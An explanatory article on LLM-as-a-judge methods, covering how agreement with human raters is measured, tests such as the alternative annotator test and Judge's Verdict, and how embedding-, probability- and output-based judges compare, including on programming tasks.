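# LLM-as-a-judge methods compared: how the type of method, the prompt and the inference settings affect agreement with human raters

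## What is an LLM judge, and how is its agreement with people measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that, with a given prompt and settings, grades or compares text or code in place of a human rater. Developers use LLM judges to rank chatbots and check the answers of question-answering systems, and researchers use them to label data. Human raters are slow and expensive, while a model can work through a large dataset in hours. How useful the model's grades are depends on how closely they match the grades people give the same items. Researchers call this match human alignment, a term that has a broader meaning elsewhere.

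Before language models could judge text, automatic scoring mostly meant counting shared words. BLEU, a 2002 metric from machine translation, and ROUGE, a 2004 metric from summarization, measure how many words and short phrases a text shares with a reference answer, a known good answer to the same task. This works tolerably when there is roughly one right way to word an answer, but two excellent travel posts about Hawaii may hardly share a phrase. String matching can fail even on short factual answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) graded nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions by hand and by machine. The chat version of Llama-2 13B, a model from Meta, scored 56.5% with human graders but 0.25% under a rule that required an exact match with a reference answer. Chat models tend to wrap an answer in a sentence, and the full sentence doesn't match the reference.

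*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made LLM judges respectable. The researchers wrote 80 two-turn questions (MT-Bench) on subjects from roleplay to coding and collected answers from six models. They asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better, and gave the same pairs to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on 85% of first-turn comparisons, while two human raters agreed with each other on 81%. Researchers, including Zheng's group, had already asked models to grade answers, but nobody had compared the results with human judgments so systematically.

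### What a judge receives and returns

The prompt always contains the response and the instruction it was meant to fulfil. It may also contain a reference answer, a rubric, or both. A rubric is a set of written criteria, often with a description of what each score means. In the simplest method, the model writes its verdict and a program reads the score from it. Some methods instead compare the model's internal vectors, and others use the probability it assigns to a text.

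That verdict takes one of two forms. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response and gives it a mark, say from 1 to 10, or a label such as "correct". In pairwise comparison, it sees two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems, from 15 pairs for 6 systems to 435 for 30. Pointwise scoring scales more easily, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences between two responses and that the marks may change if the judge model changes. Marks can be converted into comparisons by counting the response with the higher mark as the winner, which let Zheng and colleagues test GPT-4 in both forms against the same human votes.

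### Measures of agreement

Correlations capture whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's r takes each human score's distance from the human average, multiplies it by the matching judge score's distance from the judge's average, adds up the products and divides by the spread of both sets:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the human and the judge score for item i, and the bars mark averages. The result runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the judge and people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. All three stay the same if the judge is uniformly harsher or more generous.

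Mean absolute error is the average gap between the two scores, in points on the scale. Percent agreement is the share of items with identical verdicts. It seems the natural measure and it misleads easily: if people mark 90% of answers as correct, a judge that stamps "correct" on everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa takes out the luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. For the judge with the stamp, Pₒ and Pₑ are both 0.90, so kappa is 0. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, can be used when ratings are missing, and can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Plain kappa treats a 4 against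 a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5.

Suppose people give four responses the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. No scores match, so the observed agreement Pₒ is 0. The people and the judge each use four scores once, and both use 2, 3 and 4, so the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 3 × (¼ × ¼) = 0.1875. Kappa is therefore −0.1875 / 0.8125, or about −0.23.

| Measure | Result |
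|---|---|
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation | 1 |
| Exact matches | 0 of 4 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 point |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, scores treated as mere labels | −0.12 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, scores treated as quantities | 0.71 |

Every figure in the table is correct. The judge ranks the four responses in the right order but scores each one a point too high, so it is reliable for picking the best response but not for reporting their average quality. Studies that use different measures therefore cannot be ranked by their numbers. For example, a correlation of 0.85 in one paper may describe a worse judge than a kappa of 0.6 in another.

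Real judges can also rank models much as people do while giving them inaccurate scores. The simplest of the thirteen judges that Thakur and colleagues tested was a rule that accepts any answer containing a reference answer. Its ranking of nine models almost matched the human ranking, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99, but it scored every model between 10 and 22 points below the human scores. Llama-3 70B, the judge that agreed best with people on individual answers, had a ranking correlation of 0.93. Agreement figures also depend on how ties are handled. The 85% for GPT-4 on MT-Bench excludes ties and cases where its verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. If ties are included and those changed verdicts are counted as ties, GPT-4's agreement with people on the same questions is 66%, compared with 63% between people.

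Even kappa has a known flaw, which led Thakur's group to replace it with an older statistic, Scott's pi, after an earlier version of their study. Kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. A judge that says "correct" too often therefore has a lower chance level to beat, which hides some of its bias. Scott's pi pools the two raters' label frequencies before calculating chance agreement, and in the worked example it comes to −0.28. The two statistics are equal when both raters use each label at the same rate, so the difference matters mainly for judges that overuse one label.

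### Why human agreement is the yardstick

Unlike code or a sum, the quality of a summary or the tone of a reply can usually be checked only against human opinion, and people differ. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that an individual person would not match the majority label every time either, so the best score a judge can attain is below 100%, at a level that depends on the task. A judge's score means little without that level. Across the paper's 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, the human raters' agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.01, for preferences between synthetic voices, to 0.90. A judge that agreed with people at 0.3 would be far above human level on the first of these datasets and far below it on the second.

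A judge's agreement with people should therefore be compared with people's agreement with each other. GPT-4's 66% agreement with people on MT-Bench looks low but is a good result, because people agreed with each other only 63% of the time. On the trivia questions, the best judge had a high Scott's pi, about 0.88, but still fell short of the human raters' 0.96. That human figure is slightly inflated, because each rater was compared with a majority vote that included their own. Measuring a judge's agreement with itself can't replace this comparison, because a model can return the same wrong score every time.

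The test does not work when human raters barely agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random began to pass once alpha among the human raters dropped below 0.1. They advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2, as it is for most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs.

### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a statistical procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a judge can replace a human rater, which comparing two percentages by eye cannot settle. The procedure requires at least three human raters, and they recommend using 50 to 100 items.

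1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each item, work out how close the judge comes to the remaining raters, and how close the absent rater comes. For labels, closeness is the share of matches; for scores, it is the root-mean-square error with its sign reversed.
3. Find the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the absent rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
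4. Use a paired t-test to see whether the judge's share is significantly larger than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat for every rater and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three people give a summary 4, 4 and 5, and the judge gives it 4. If we set the third person aside and compare both their score and the judge's with the other two, the judge wins the item because it matches them while the third person is a point off. If we set the first person aside instead, the item is a tie because that person and the judge gave the same score.

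The average advantage probability is the average of the judge's shares over all raters. It is the chance that the judge's verdict matches the group at least as well as the verdict of a randomly chosen rater. It is useful for comparing judges, but because ties count in the judge's favour, a value above 0.5 does not mean that the judge is better than a person.

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model instead of a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge therefore gets the largest allowance when it is compared with the best raters, which is defensible on cost grounds but awkward for quality control. The result also depends heavily on ε. Nearly every model they checked passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05.

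They ran the test on six models of the GPT-4o generation and ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the benchmark first used to make the case for LLM judges. GPT-4o failed there even though it matched the majority verdict on 68% of items, about as often as the experts matched one another (66%), and had an average advantage probability of 0.77. The small amount of data may partly explain the failure. Each item in that sample had about two raters, so setting one aside usually left only one other, and each rater had covered only 82 items on average. A failed test means that the evidence did not justify replacing human raters with the judge, but it does not show that the judge is worse than a person.

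The results on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that experts scored from 1 to 5, were the opposite of those in the worked example. Mistral 7B, a small open model, had the lowest Pearson correlation with the experts of the six models, 0.12, and the highest average advantage probability, 0.62. This was mostly due to one criterion, factual consistency, on which the experts gave a 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral's scores were skewed in much the same way, while the other models gave a 5 about 30% of the time. Mistral's scores were nearly always close to the experts' but were almost no help in identifying faulty summaries.

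The procedure requires the same people to rate every item, which is rare in crowdsourced data. In the 2026 study, 11 of the 20 datasets did not qualify. AltRA-Test, the successor from an overlapping team, drops this requirement. It draws three human ratings for each item and computes Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating and computes alpha again. It repeats this over many random resamplings of the data. The judge passes if alpha reliably falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha). If the human alpha is 0.6, the disagreement is 0.4 and alpha may fall by up to 0.04.

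This round tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. Even so, only 71 of 201 pairings of a judge with a dataset passed (35.3%), or 95 (47.3%) when each judge used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues found that the dataset mattered more than the judge or the prompt. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews. None passed on a dataset about loneliness, where agreement among people was 0.90 and swapping in even the best judge lowered the panel's agreement to 0.61.

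### The two steps of Judge's Verdict

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA designed a test to address the weakness of correlation as a measure of agreement. Three expert annotators compared 1,994 machine-generated answers with reference answers and scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then gave 54 models the same task.

The first step asks for a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of the three human marks. In the second step the model joins the three people as a fourth rater. Its average kappa with them, κ(judge), goes up against the kappas that the people have with one another:

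z = (κ(judge) − mean human κ) / standard deviation of human κ

A judge with a z between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like". One with a z above 1 is "super-consistent", meaning that it agrees with the people more than they agree among themselves, and one with a z below −1 fails.

Of the 36 models that passed the first step, 27 also passed the second, 23 as human-like and 4 as super-consistent. The other nine correlated well enough with the human marks but failed on agreement. GPT-4o, for example, had a correlation of 0.82 but a kappa of 0.73, compared with a human average of 0.80. These failures show why the second step is needed. The exact cutoff for human-like is less reliable, because its standard deviation is calculated from only three values, one for each pair of the three annotators. Han and colleagues also let the human average vary with the model added to the group, although their printed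 formula uses only the human pairs and would give the same average for every model. As a result, Llama-3.1 70B gets a positive z-score with a kappa of 0.798, below the human figure of 0.801.

### When a judge agrees with the consensus more than people do

Han's group suggests two explanations for its four super-consistent models. The models may identify the right answer more reliably than any one person does, or they may overlook nuances in hard cases where people have good reasons to disagree. The group's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The effect is also small, with the four kappas ranging from 0.804 to 0.813, a lead of at most 0.012.

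Matching the group better than individual people do is easier than it sounds. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge which always predicted the majority label would have an average advantage probability of 1. If the rater being compared with the judge chose the majority label, the two tie. Otherwise, at least as many of the other raters chose the majority label as chose that rater's label, so the judge does at least as well. The same holds for scores if the judge predicts the mean. Individual ratings reflect some carelessness and personal taste, which average out across the group, so a judge that predicts the average well will look better than the individual raters. Exceeding human agreement therefore shows that a judge predicts the group well, but showing that the group is right requires outside evidence.

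There is only a little evidence on whether judges that agree with people are also right. One of the 20 datasets in the AltRA-Test study, a set of small photographs called CIFAR-10H, has correct labels that do not depend on the raters. Individual people got 94% of them right. Nine combinations of model and prompt did at least as well, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 that did worse passed. So when a question has a definite answer that most people know, passing the test is associated with being right. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues showed raters GPT-4's reasoning whenever its judgment differed from theirs. The raters called the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of these disagreements were evidently due to haste, though a fluent explanation can also persuade people to abandon a sound opinion.

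No test of this kind can detect errors that the judge shares with the raters, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge. Such tests can also miss the views of a minority. Omar and colleagues used a dataset of conversations rated for safety, in which the annotators fall into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed against the whole pool of annotators, but only Gemma-3 12B passed when a pass was required within each group. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and both versions of GPT-5.6, failed among the Latinx annotators.

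## How do the different families of methods turn a model into a score?

All these tests start from a judge's score. Embedding-based methods get this score from the model's internal vectors, probability-based methods from its probabilities, and output-based methods from its written verdict. Each token (a word or part of a word) has its own vector, which is a long list of numbers.

This division comes from *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a study of judges on programming tasks. Wang and colleagues adapted it from *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey in *Computational Linguistics*. The survey put metrics built on vectors or probabilities in one group and gave prompted models, fine-tuned models and collaborations between people and models a group each. Wang and colleagues instead sorted methods by what they take from the model,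 so they separated vectors from probabilities and put fine-tuned judges with prompted ones, because both write out a verdict.

### Embedding-based methods

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to fix a weakness of metrics that count shared words. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore compares vectors, which can be close even when the words differ.

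Suppose the reference is "foreign cars" and the response is "new cars". BERT, a Google model from 2018 that reads text but does not write it, processes the two phrases separately and produces a vector for each token. The vectors depend on the surrounding words, so even "cars" has a slightly different vector in each phrase. The next step is to compute the cosine similarity of every reference token with every response token: multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. A result of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. With invented similarities, the table might look like this:

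| Reference token | Similarity to "new" | Similarity to "cars" |
|---|---|---|
| "foreign" | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| "cars" | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Recall measures how much of the reference the response covers. It is the average of the best match in each row, (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.75. Precision measures how much of the response has a counterpart in the reference, and averages the best match in each column, (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.70. The usual final score, F1, combines the two:

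F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.70 × 0.75 / 1.45 ≈ 0.72

A rambling response that mentions everything in the reference would have high recall but low precision, and F1 would fall between them.

An optional weighting gives rare tokens more influence. Each token's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain it. If "foreign" had a weight of 3 and "cars" a weight of 1, recall would be (3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9) / 4 = 0.675. Raw scores fall in a narrow range, which makes them hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated the average score b for a million pairs of random sentences and rescaled each score to (score − b) / (1 − b). If b is 0.6, a recall of 0.75 becomes 0.375. Rescaling does not change how well the scores correlate with human scores.

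BERTScore matched both reference tokens in the table to the same response token, "cars". MoverScore, another 2019 metric, prevents this double use by treating the comparison as a transport problem. Each token carries some weight, and moving weight from one token to another counts as the weight multiplied by the distance between their vectors. The score is the lowest total that turns one text into the other. If each token in the example carries half the weight and distance is 1 minus similarity, moving "foreign" to "new" and "cars" to "cars" gives ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.30. The other pairing gives 0.50, so the score is 0.30. The full method also works on short phrases and gives rare words more weight.

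Both metrics still measure how closely a response resembles a reference. A correct program that solves the task differently from the reference loses points, whichever model supplies the vectors. A few newer embedding methods don't need a reference. Gao and colleagues describe one for question-answering systems, in which a language model writes several questions that the answer would fit, and the method then measures how similar their vectors are to that of the original question. An off-topic answer leads to questions that differ from the original, which lowers its score.

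### Probability-based methods

A model that writes text has to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Running a finished text through the model therefore gives a probability for each token that the text actually contains. The score is the average of the logarithms:

log p(out | in) = (1/n) × Σ log p(outₖ | in, out₁ … outₖ₋₁)

"Out" is the text to be scored, n is its number of tokens, and "in" is the text the model is given before it. If a response has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, their natural logarithms are −0.69 and −2.30, and the score is their average, −1.50. The highest possible score is 0. Without the division by n, long responses would nearly always score lower than short ones, because every extra token adds a negative number. For example, three tokens with a probability of 0.3 each have a lower total than the two-token response (−3.61 against −3.00)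 but a higher average (−1.20 against −1.50).

In *GPTScore*, Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023) used instructions to control which quality this kind of score measures. To grade a summary for fluency, they give the model a request for a fluent and grammatical summary, followed by the source text and the finished summary. They then use the summary's probability as its score, without having the model write anything. They assume that a good response is a likely continuation of a request for a good response. They can measure a different quality by changing the request, without retraining the model, and the paper covers 22 qualities, from factuality to likeability.

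The meaning of the score depends on the text the model reads before the response. If that text is the instruction or source document, the method needs no reference, and the score reflects how naturally the response follows from the task. If it is a reference, the score reflects how predictable the response is given a good answer. The model can also read the response first, with the probability of the reference as the score. A response that leaves out half the content then scores lower, because the missing half of the reference is harder to predict.

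Fu and colleagues mostly chose the GPTScore variant that matched what the human raters had seen, so if the raters had judged summaries against the source, the model got the source too. But Wang's group found that the published code differs from the paper's formula and takes the harmonic mean of the scores in the two directions, from response to reference and from reference to response. For their own tests they used the code's version and added the instruction to both directions. Two studies that both report a "GPTScore" may therefore have calculated it differently.

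The remaining option is to put nothing before the response. The probability then measures only how ordinary the text is, which is a poor guide to quality but a useful baseline. *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model* (Jia, Ren and colleagues, 2023) uses it in FFLM, a metric for whether a summary sticks to its source. Suppose the summary "profits rose" scores −2.0 with nothing before it and −0.5 after a source that reports rising profits, a gain of 1.5. With the same source, "profits fell" might drop from −2.1 to −2.6, a loss of 0.5. Using the change as the score removes much of the advantage that a common sentence has over an unusual one.

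FFLM adds a third probability, that of the summary after the model has read both the source and a copy of the summary. A faithful summary is already fairly predictable from the source, so the copy should raise its probability only slightly. If the copy makes a large difference, the summary probably contains something that the source doesn't. FFLM combines the three probabilities and gives more weight to improbable tokens, on the assumption that the errors are in those tokens.

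### Output-based methods

The simplest way to get a verdict from a model is to ask for one. This short grading prompt is modelled on one from Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), *Beyond the Surface*:

> Rate how well the response below carries out the instruction, from 1 (very poor) to 9 (very good). Reply with "Score:" and the number. The instruction is "How can I work more efficiently?" and the response is "Plan your day and start with the most important task."

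If the model replies with text such as "Score: 7", a short program has to extract the score. Wang's group used a program that searched for fixed patterns, such as "Overall:" followed by a number, or a number in double square brackets. They recorded a score of −1 if nothing matched or the number was above 10. When the model compared two responses and the program couldn't read its verdict, they counted the result as a draw.

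This penalty can outweigh all the judge's other scores. Suppose people give four responses the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives the same scores, but its last reply matches none of the expected patterns. The recorded scores are then 2, 3, 4 and −1, and Pearson's correlation falls from 1 to −0.48. Discarding the unreadable reply, as G-Eval's code does, would leave the correlation at 1. A low correlation for a small or old model may therefore partly reflect bad formatting. Gao and colleagues report that early models sometimes gave unusable replies or refused to grade, and that the problem has practically disappeared in stronger models.

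Besides a mark or a choice between two responses, a prompt can ask the model to rank several responses at once, answer a yes-or-no question such as whether a summary is faithful, or find errors of predefined types, as professional translation assessors do, according to the survey. The prompt can also request reasons. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) uses two nearly identical grading prompts, only one of which tells the model to write a short explanation before the score.

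Output-based methods have three branches:

- Plain prompting sends one prompt and takes one reply. Wang's group used greedy decoding for it, which always takes the most probable next token and makes the reply nearly repeatable.
- Frameworks build a longer procedure around an untrained model. G-Eval, for example, has the model write out evaluation steps and then averages 20 scores, while BatchEval grades responses in groups over several rounds.
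- Fine-tuned judges, such as Auto-J and Prometheus 2, are models that developers have trained further on example judgments, often ones written by GPT-4.

### What each family requires

| | Embedding-based | Probability-based | Output-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Nearly always | Optional | Optional |
| Access to the model | Token vectors | Probabilities of the tokens in a given text | The written reply |
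| Human or model judgments for training | None | None | Only for fine-tuned judges |
| Computation | One pass over each text, usually with a small model | One to three passes over the text | At least one reply, written token by token |
| Explanation of the score | No | No | If the prompt asks for one |

The choice of method often depends on what access the model's provider gives. Many companies return only the finished text, which rules out the first two families. Even those that return probabilities may not return the ones a method needs. Wang's group ran GPTScore and FFLM on davinci-002, an old OpenAI model, because later ones give probabilities only for tokens they generate, not for a response supplied in the prompt. A weak result for a probability-based method may therefore be partly due to the model it was run on.

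Output-based methods work with any model that can follow instructions, but they take more compute than methods that use vectors or token probabilities. A model can compute those in a single pass over the text, whereas it has to generate a reply one token at a time. A bare score takes only a few tokens, but an explanation can take hundreds, and G-Eval repeats the scoring 20 times.

The explanation helps anyone who has to find out why a response scored badly, which a BERTScore of 0.72 doesn't show. But the explanation is also generated text, and it may not describe how the model arrived at the score. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) adds that small changes to the prompt can alter written verdicts, and that researchers may be unable to reproduce last year's scores because companies keep updating their commercial models. Someone who keeps a copy of BERT can recompute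 a BERTScore at any time.

### Reading the probabilities of the possible scores

The three families overlap when a method asks for a verdict but uses more than the model's reply. An example from Lai and colleagues shows why this might help. Human raters scored two answers to a question about working efficiently, giving a 7 to a sensible answer and a 5 to one that recommended coffee and more breaks. The model gave both a 7, but its probabilities for the other scores differed widely between the two answers, a difference that is lost when only the most probable score is kept.

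With an open model, these probabilities are easy to compute. Just before the score, the model has a raw number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. As Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, write it, the probability of score k is

P(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of the token for score k and the sum runs over the valid scores only. The result is the judgment distribution, the probability the judge gives to each possible score.

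Commercial models may allow an approximation of the score probabilities. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes how to ask for a score and request the five most probable tokens at each position in the reply. A program finds the position of the score, keeps the candidates that are valid scores and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the candidates are "4" at 0.45, "3" at 0.30, "5" at 0.10 and two words that aren't scores. The three scores add up to 0.85, so rescaling gives 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. Any score missing from the list gets a probability of zero, which is slightly too low.

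Some methods give the model a grading prompt and compute the score from the probabilities of its possible verdicts. GPTScore instead uses the probability of the response's own words, so it can give a low score to a strange but correct response that could score well under the other methods.

### Judges that read hidden states

A language model passes each token's vector through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs an updated vector called a hidden state. The model normally predicts the next token from the last hidden state only. Lai and colleagues extracted a score from every layer of two open models and found that at least one middle layer matched the human scores better than the last layer did. The best layer varied by dataset, so their method, LAGER, combines all the layers.

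1. Give the model a grading prompt and stop at the position where the score should appear.
2. Take the hidden state at that position from every layer, including the initial vector before the first layer.
3. Multiply each one by the matrix that the model normally applies only to its last layer. This gives every layer its own logit for every possible score.
4. Add up the logits across the layers, with a weight for each layer.
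5. Turn the sums into probabilities with the formula above. Multiply each score by its probability and add up the results.

In a simple example with a scale from 1 to 3 and two layers, the last layer's logits for the three scores are 0, 2 and 1, and the middle layer's are 2, 2 and 0. Both layers get a weight of ½, so the combined logits are 1, 2 and 0.5. The probabilities are then 0.23, 0.63 and 0.14, and the final score is 1 × 0.23 + 2 × 0.63 + 3 × 0.14, or about 1.91. The last layer alone would give 2.15. The most probable score is 2 in both cases, so a judge that reported only that score would not show that the middle layer lowers the result.

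The weights can all be equal, or they can be tuned on a small set of human-scored responses. Tuning adjusts only one number per layer, plus one for the initial vector, and does not change the model. Lai and colleagues tuned the weights once for each model and used the same weights in all their tests.

The table compares LAGER with two simpler ways of scoring: taking the most probable score from the last layer, and averaging the possible scores weighted by the last layer's probabilities. It gives Spearman correlations with human scores from 1 to 5, averaged over three benchmarks (FLASK, HelpSteer and BiGGen Bench) and over prompts with and without reasoning.

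| Model | Top score | Probability-weighted score | LAGER, equal weights | LAGER, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.484 |
| InternLM3 8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.570 |

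Tuned LAGER gave the highest correlation for every model, though its lead over the probability-weighted score ranged from 0.01 to 0.075. With tuned LAGER, Llama 3.3 70B also beat GPT-4o-mini, which reached 0.547 with probability-weighted scores. GPT-4o-mini is a commercial model whose hidden states are not available. The correlations are still modest, and a judge at 0.57 ranks many responses in a different order than people would.

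How much the hidden states help depends on the model. On FLASK, without reasoning, InternLM3 rose from 0.423 to 0.515 when the weighted score replaced the top score. Adding the other layers with equal weights lowered it to 0.449, and the layers helped only after tuning, which raised it to 0.545. For Mistral 7B, the weighted score was slightly worse than the top score (0.239 against 0.266), but adding the layers raised it to 0.338 even without tuning. It is therefore worth collecting the small set of human scores needed for tuning when using a new model.

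Lai and colleagues suspect that the last layer loses some detail because its function is to predict the next token. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked at this more directly in *Opening LLM Judges* by editing the hidden states of 41 judges as they compared two answers. Edits could reliably flip the verdict starting at a median of 58% of the way through the layers, but the verdict could be read with the model's own output matrix only from about 91%. Something that determined the choice was therefore present much earlier, in a form the matrix couldn't decode.

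They therefore trained probes, small classifiers that learn from human-labelled examples to predict the better answer from a hidden state. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark where the more polished answer is deliberately the worse one, the written verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels 45.6% of the time on average, even after the researchers balanced the order of the two answers. Probes on the same judges reached 84.6%, but this overstates how well they detect quality, because always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The judges' hidden states therefore contained some information about quality that was missing from their verdicts.

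Across eight benchmarks, the probes averaged 72.1% and the order-balanced verdicts 62.5%. The probes' gain over a single verdict was largest where length alone predicted the human choice well, and close to zero where length was uninformative. Probes had no advantage on two further tasks, where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric. LAGER's gains, however, came from scoring single answers. The two studies used different tasks and different ways of reading the hidden states, so neither result refutes the other, but LAGER's improvement may not hold everywhere.

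A probe can also be trained on another model's scores instead of human ones. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3, a large model, score solutions to mathematics and science problems on five qualities, such as logic and fluency. They then ran the same grading prompts through models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, condensed each layer's hidden states into a short list of features, and trained simple classifiers on these features to predict DeepSeek-V3's scores. With fewer than 100 examples per score level, the classifiers typically predicted those scores much better than the small models' written verdicts did. This makes grading much cheaper. But the study tested the classifiers against DeepSeek-V3's scores, not human ones, and they presumably inherit its errors.

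Lyu and colleagues edit the judge's hidden state, rather than only reading it, to reproduce the spread of human ratings on each item. A small trained component predicts a correction from the hidden state and the judge's initial logits and adds it at one layer, after which the remaining layers run as usual. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge, the average distance between its score probabilities and the human ones fell from 0.565 to 0.352 over 14 benchmarks, where 0 would be a perfect match. Most of this improvement did not require access to the hidden states, since a method that only recalibrated the judge's score probabilities reached 0.377.

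The broadest comparison comes from *JudgeBreak*, a 2026 benchmark with 95 settings that include creative writing, safety and ten languages. Probes on Qwen3-32B, an open model, picked the better text in 78.1% of cases on average. Several reward models (models trained to score responses so that other models can learn from the scores) and GPT-5.4 with a plain grading prompt reached at most 70.1%. However, probes learn from labelled examples, while GPT-5.4 had only its instructions, and optimizing its prompt narrowed the gap on some tasks. The probes also didn't help where the human raters disagreed with each other. On creativity ratings from Chatbot Arena and on a dataset of preferences from different cultures, every method reached only about 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

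## Which family agrees best with human raters on the same material?

The families can be compared fairly only if every method scores the same responses and is checked against the same human ratings. Wang and colleagues made this comparison on three programming tasks performed by a model: code translation (rewriting a program in another programming language), code generation (writing a function from a description) and code summarization (briefly describing what a piece of code does).

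For each task, the researchers drew 50 instructions from an existing dataset. Three models, picked at random from twelve open code models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, answered each instruction, giving 450 responses in all. Two people who knew the programming languages scored every response. They first rated how well it fitted the instruction and how good it was in itself, then gave an overall score from 1 to 5. The human score is the average of the two overall scores.

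The researchers first had to repair the datasets. Many reference summaries were wrong, so they kept only instructions whose reference had at least 15 tokens and checked each one by hand. In code generation, the models had only the names of a project's own functions and used them so badly that people could not score the results sensibly. The researchers switched to tasks with at most five such functions and had GPT-4o write a short description of each.

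They then ran 18 scoring methods. Five count shared words or characters, including ROUGE-L, METEOR and ChrF++. Two are embedding-based (BERTScore and MoverScore) and two are probability-based (GPTScore and FFLM). The other nine are output-based: three models with a plain prompt, two frameworks running on GPT-4o, two fine-tuned judges and the two models they were fine-tuned from. The table gives each group's best Pearson correlation with the human scores, multiplied by 100.

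| | Translation | Generation | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-based | 81.32 (BatchEval) | 68.51 (DeepSeek-V2.5, plain prompt) | 26.19 (G-Eval) |
| Embedding-based | 32.49 (BERTScore) | 47.35 (MoverScore) | 29.44 (MoverScore) |
| Probability-based | 34.77 (GPTScore) | 45.42 (GPTScore) | −8.71 (FFLM) |
| Shared words or characters | 34.23 (ChrF++) | 65.55 (METEOR) | 47.01 (ROUGE-L) |
| The two people with each other | 85.86 | 79.70 | 73.74 |

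Output-based methods agreed best with human raters on translation, by a wide margin. On generation, the best of them had a correlation only 0.03 higher than METEOR's. With 150 responses per task, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.69 is roughly 0.59 to 0.76, so the two are tied. On summarization, ROUGE-L beat every language model, though it also fell well short of the human raters.

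Wang and colleagues conclude that output-based methods with large models come close to human raters on translation and generation. The remaining gap is larger than it looks in the table, because the last row compares one person with another, while the other rows compare a method with the average of two people, which is less noisy. If the two raters correlate at r, a third person who also correlated at r with each of them would correlate with their average at r / √((1 + r) / 2). That is about 0.89 for translation, 0.84 for generation and 0.79 for summarization. The best judge is not far below this level on translation (0.81) but is clearly below it on generation (0.69).

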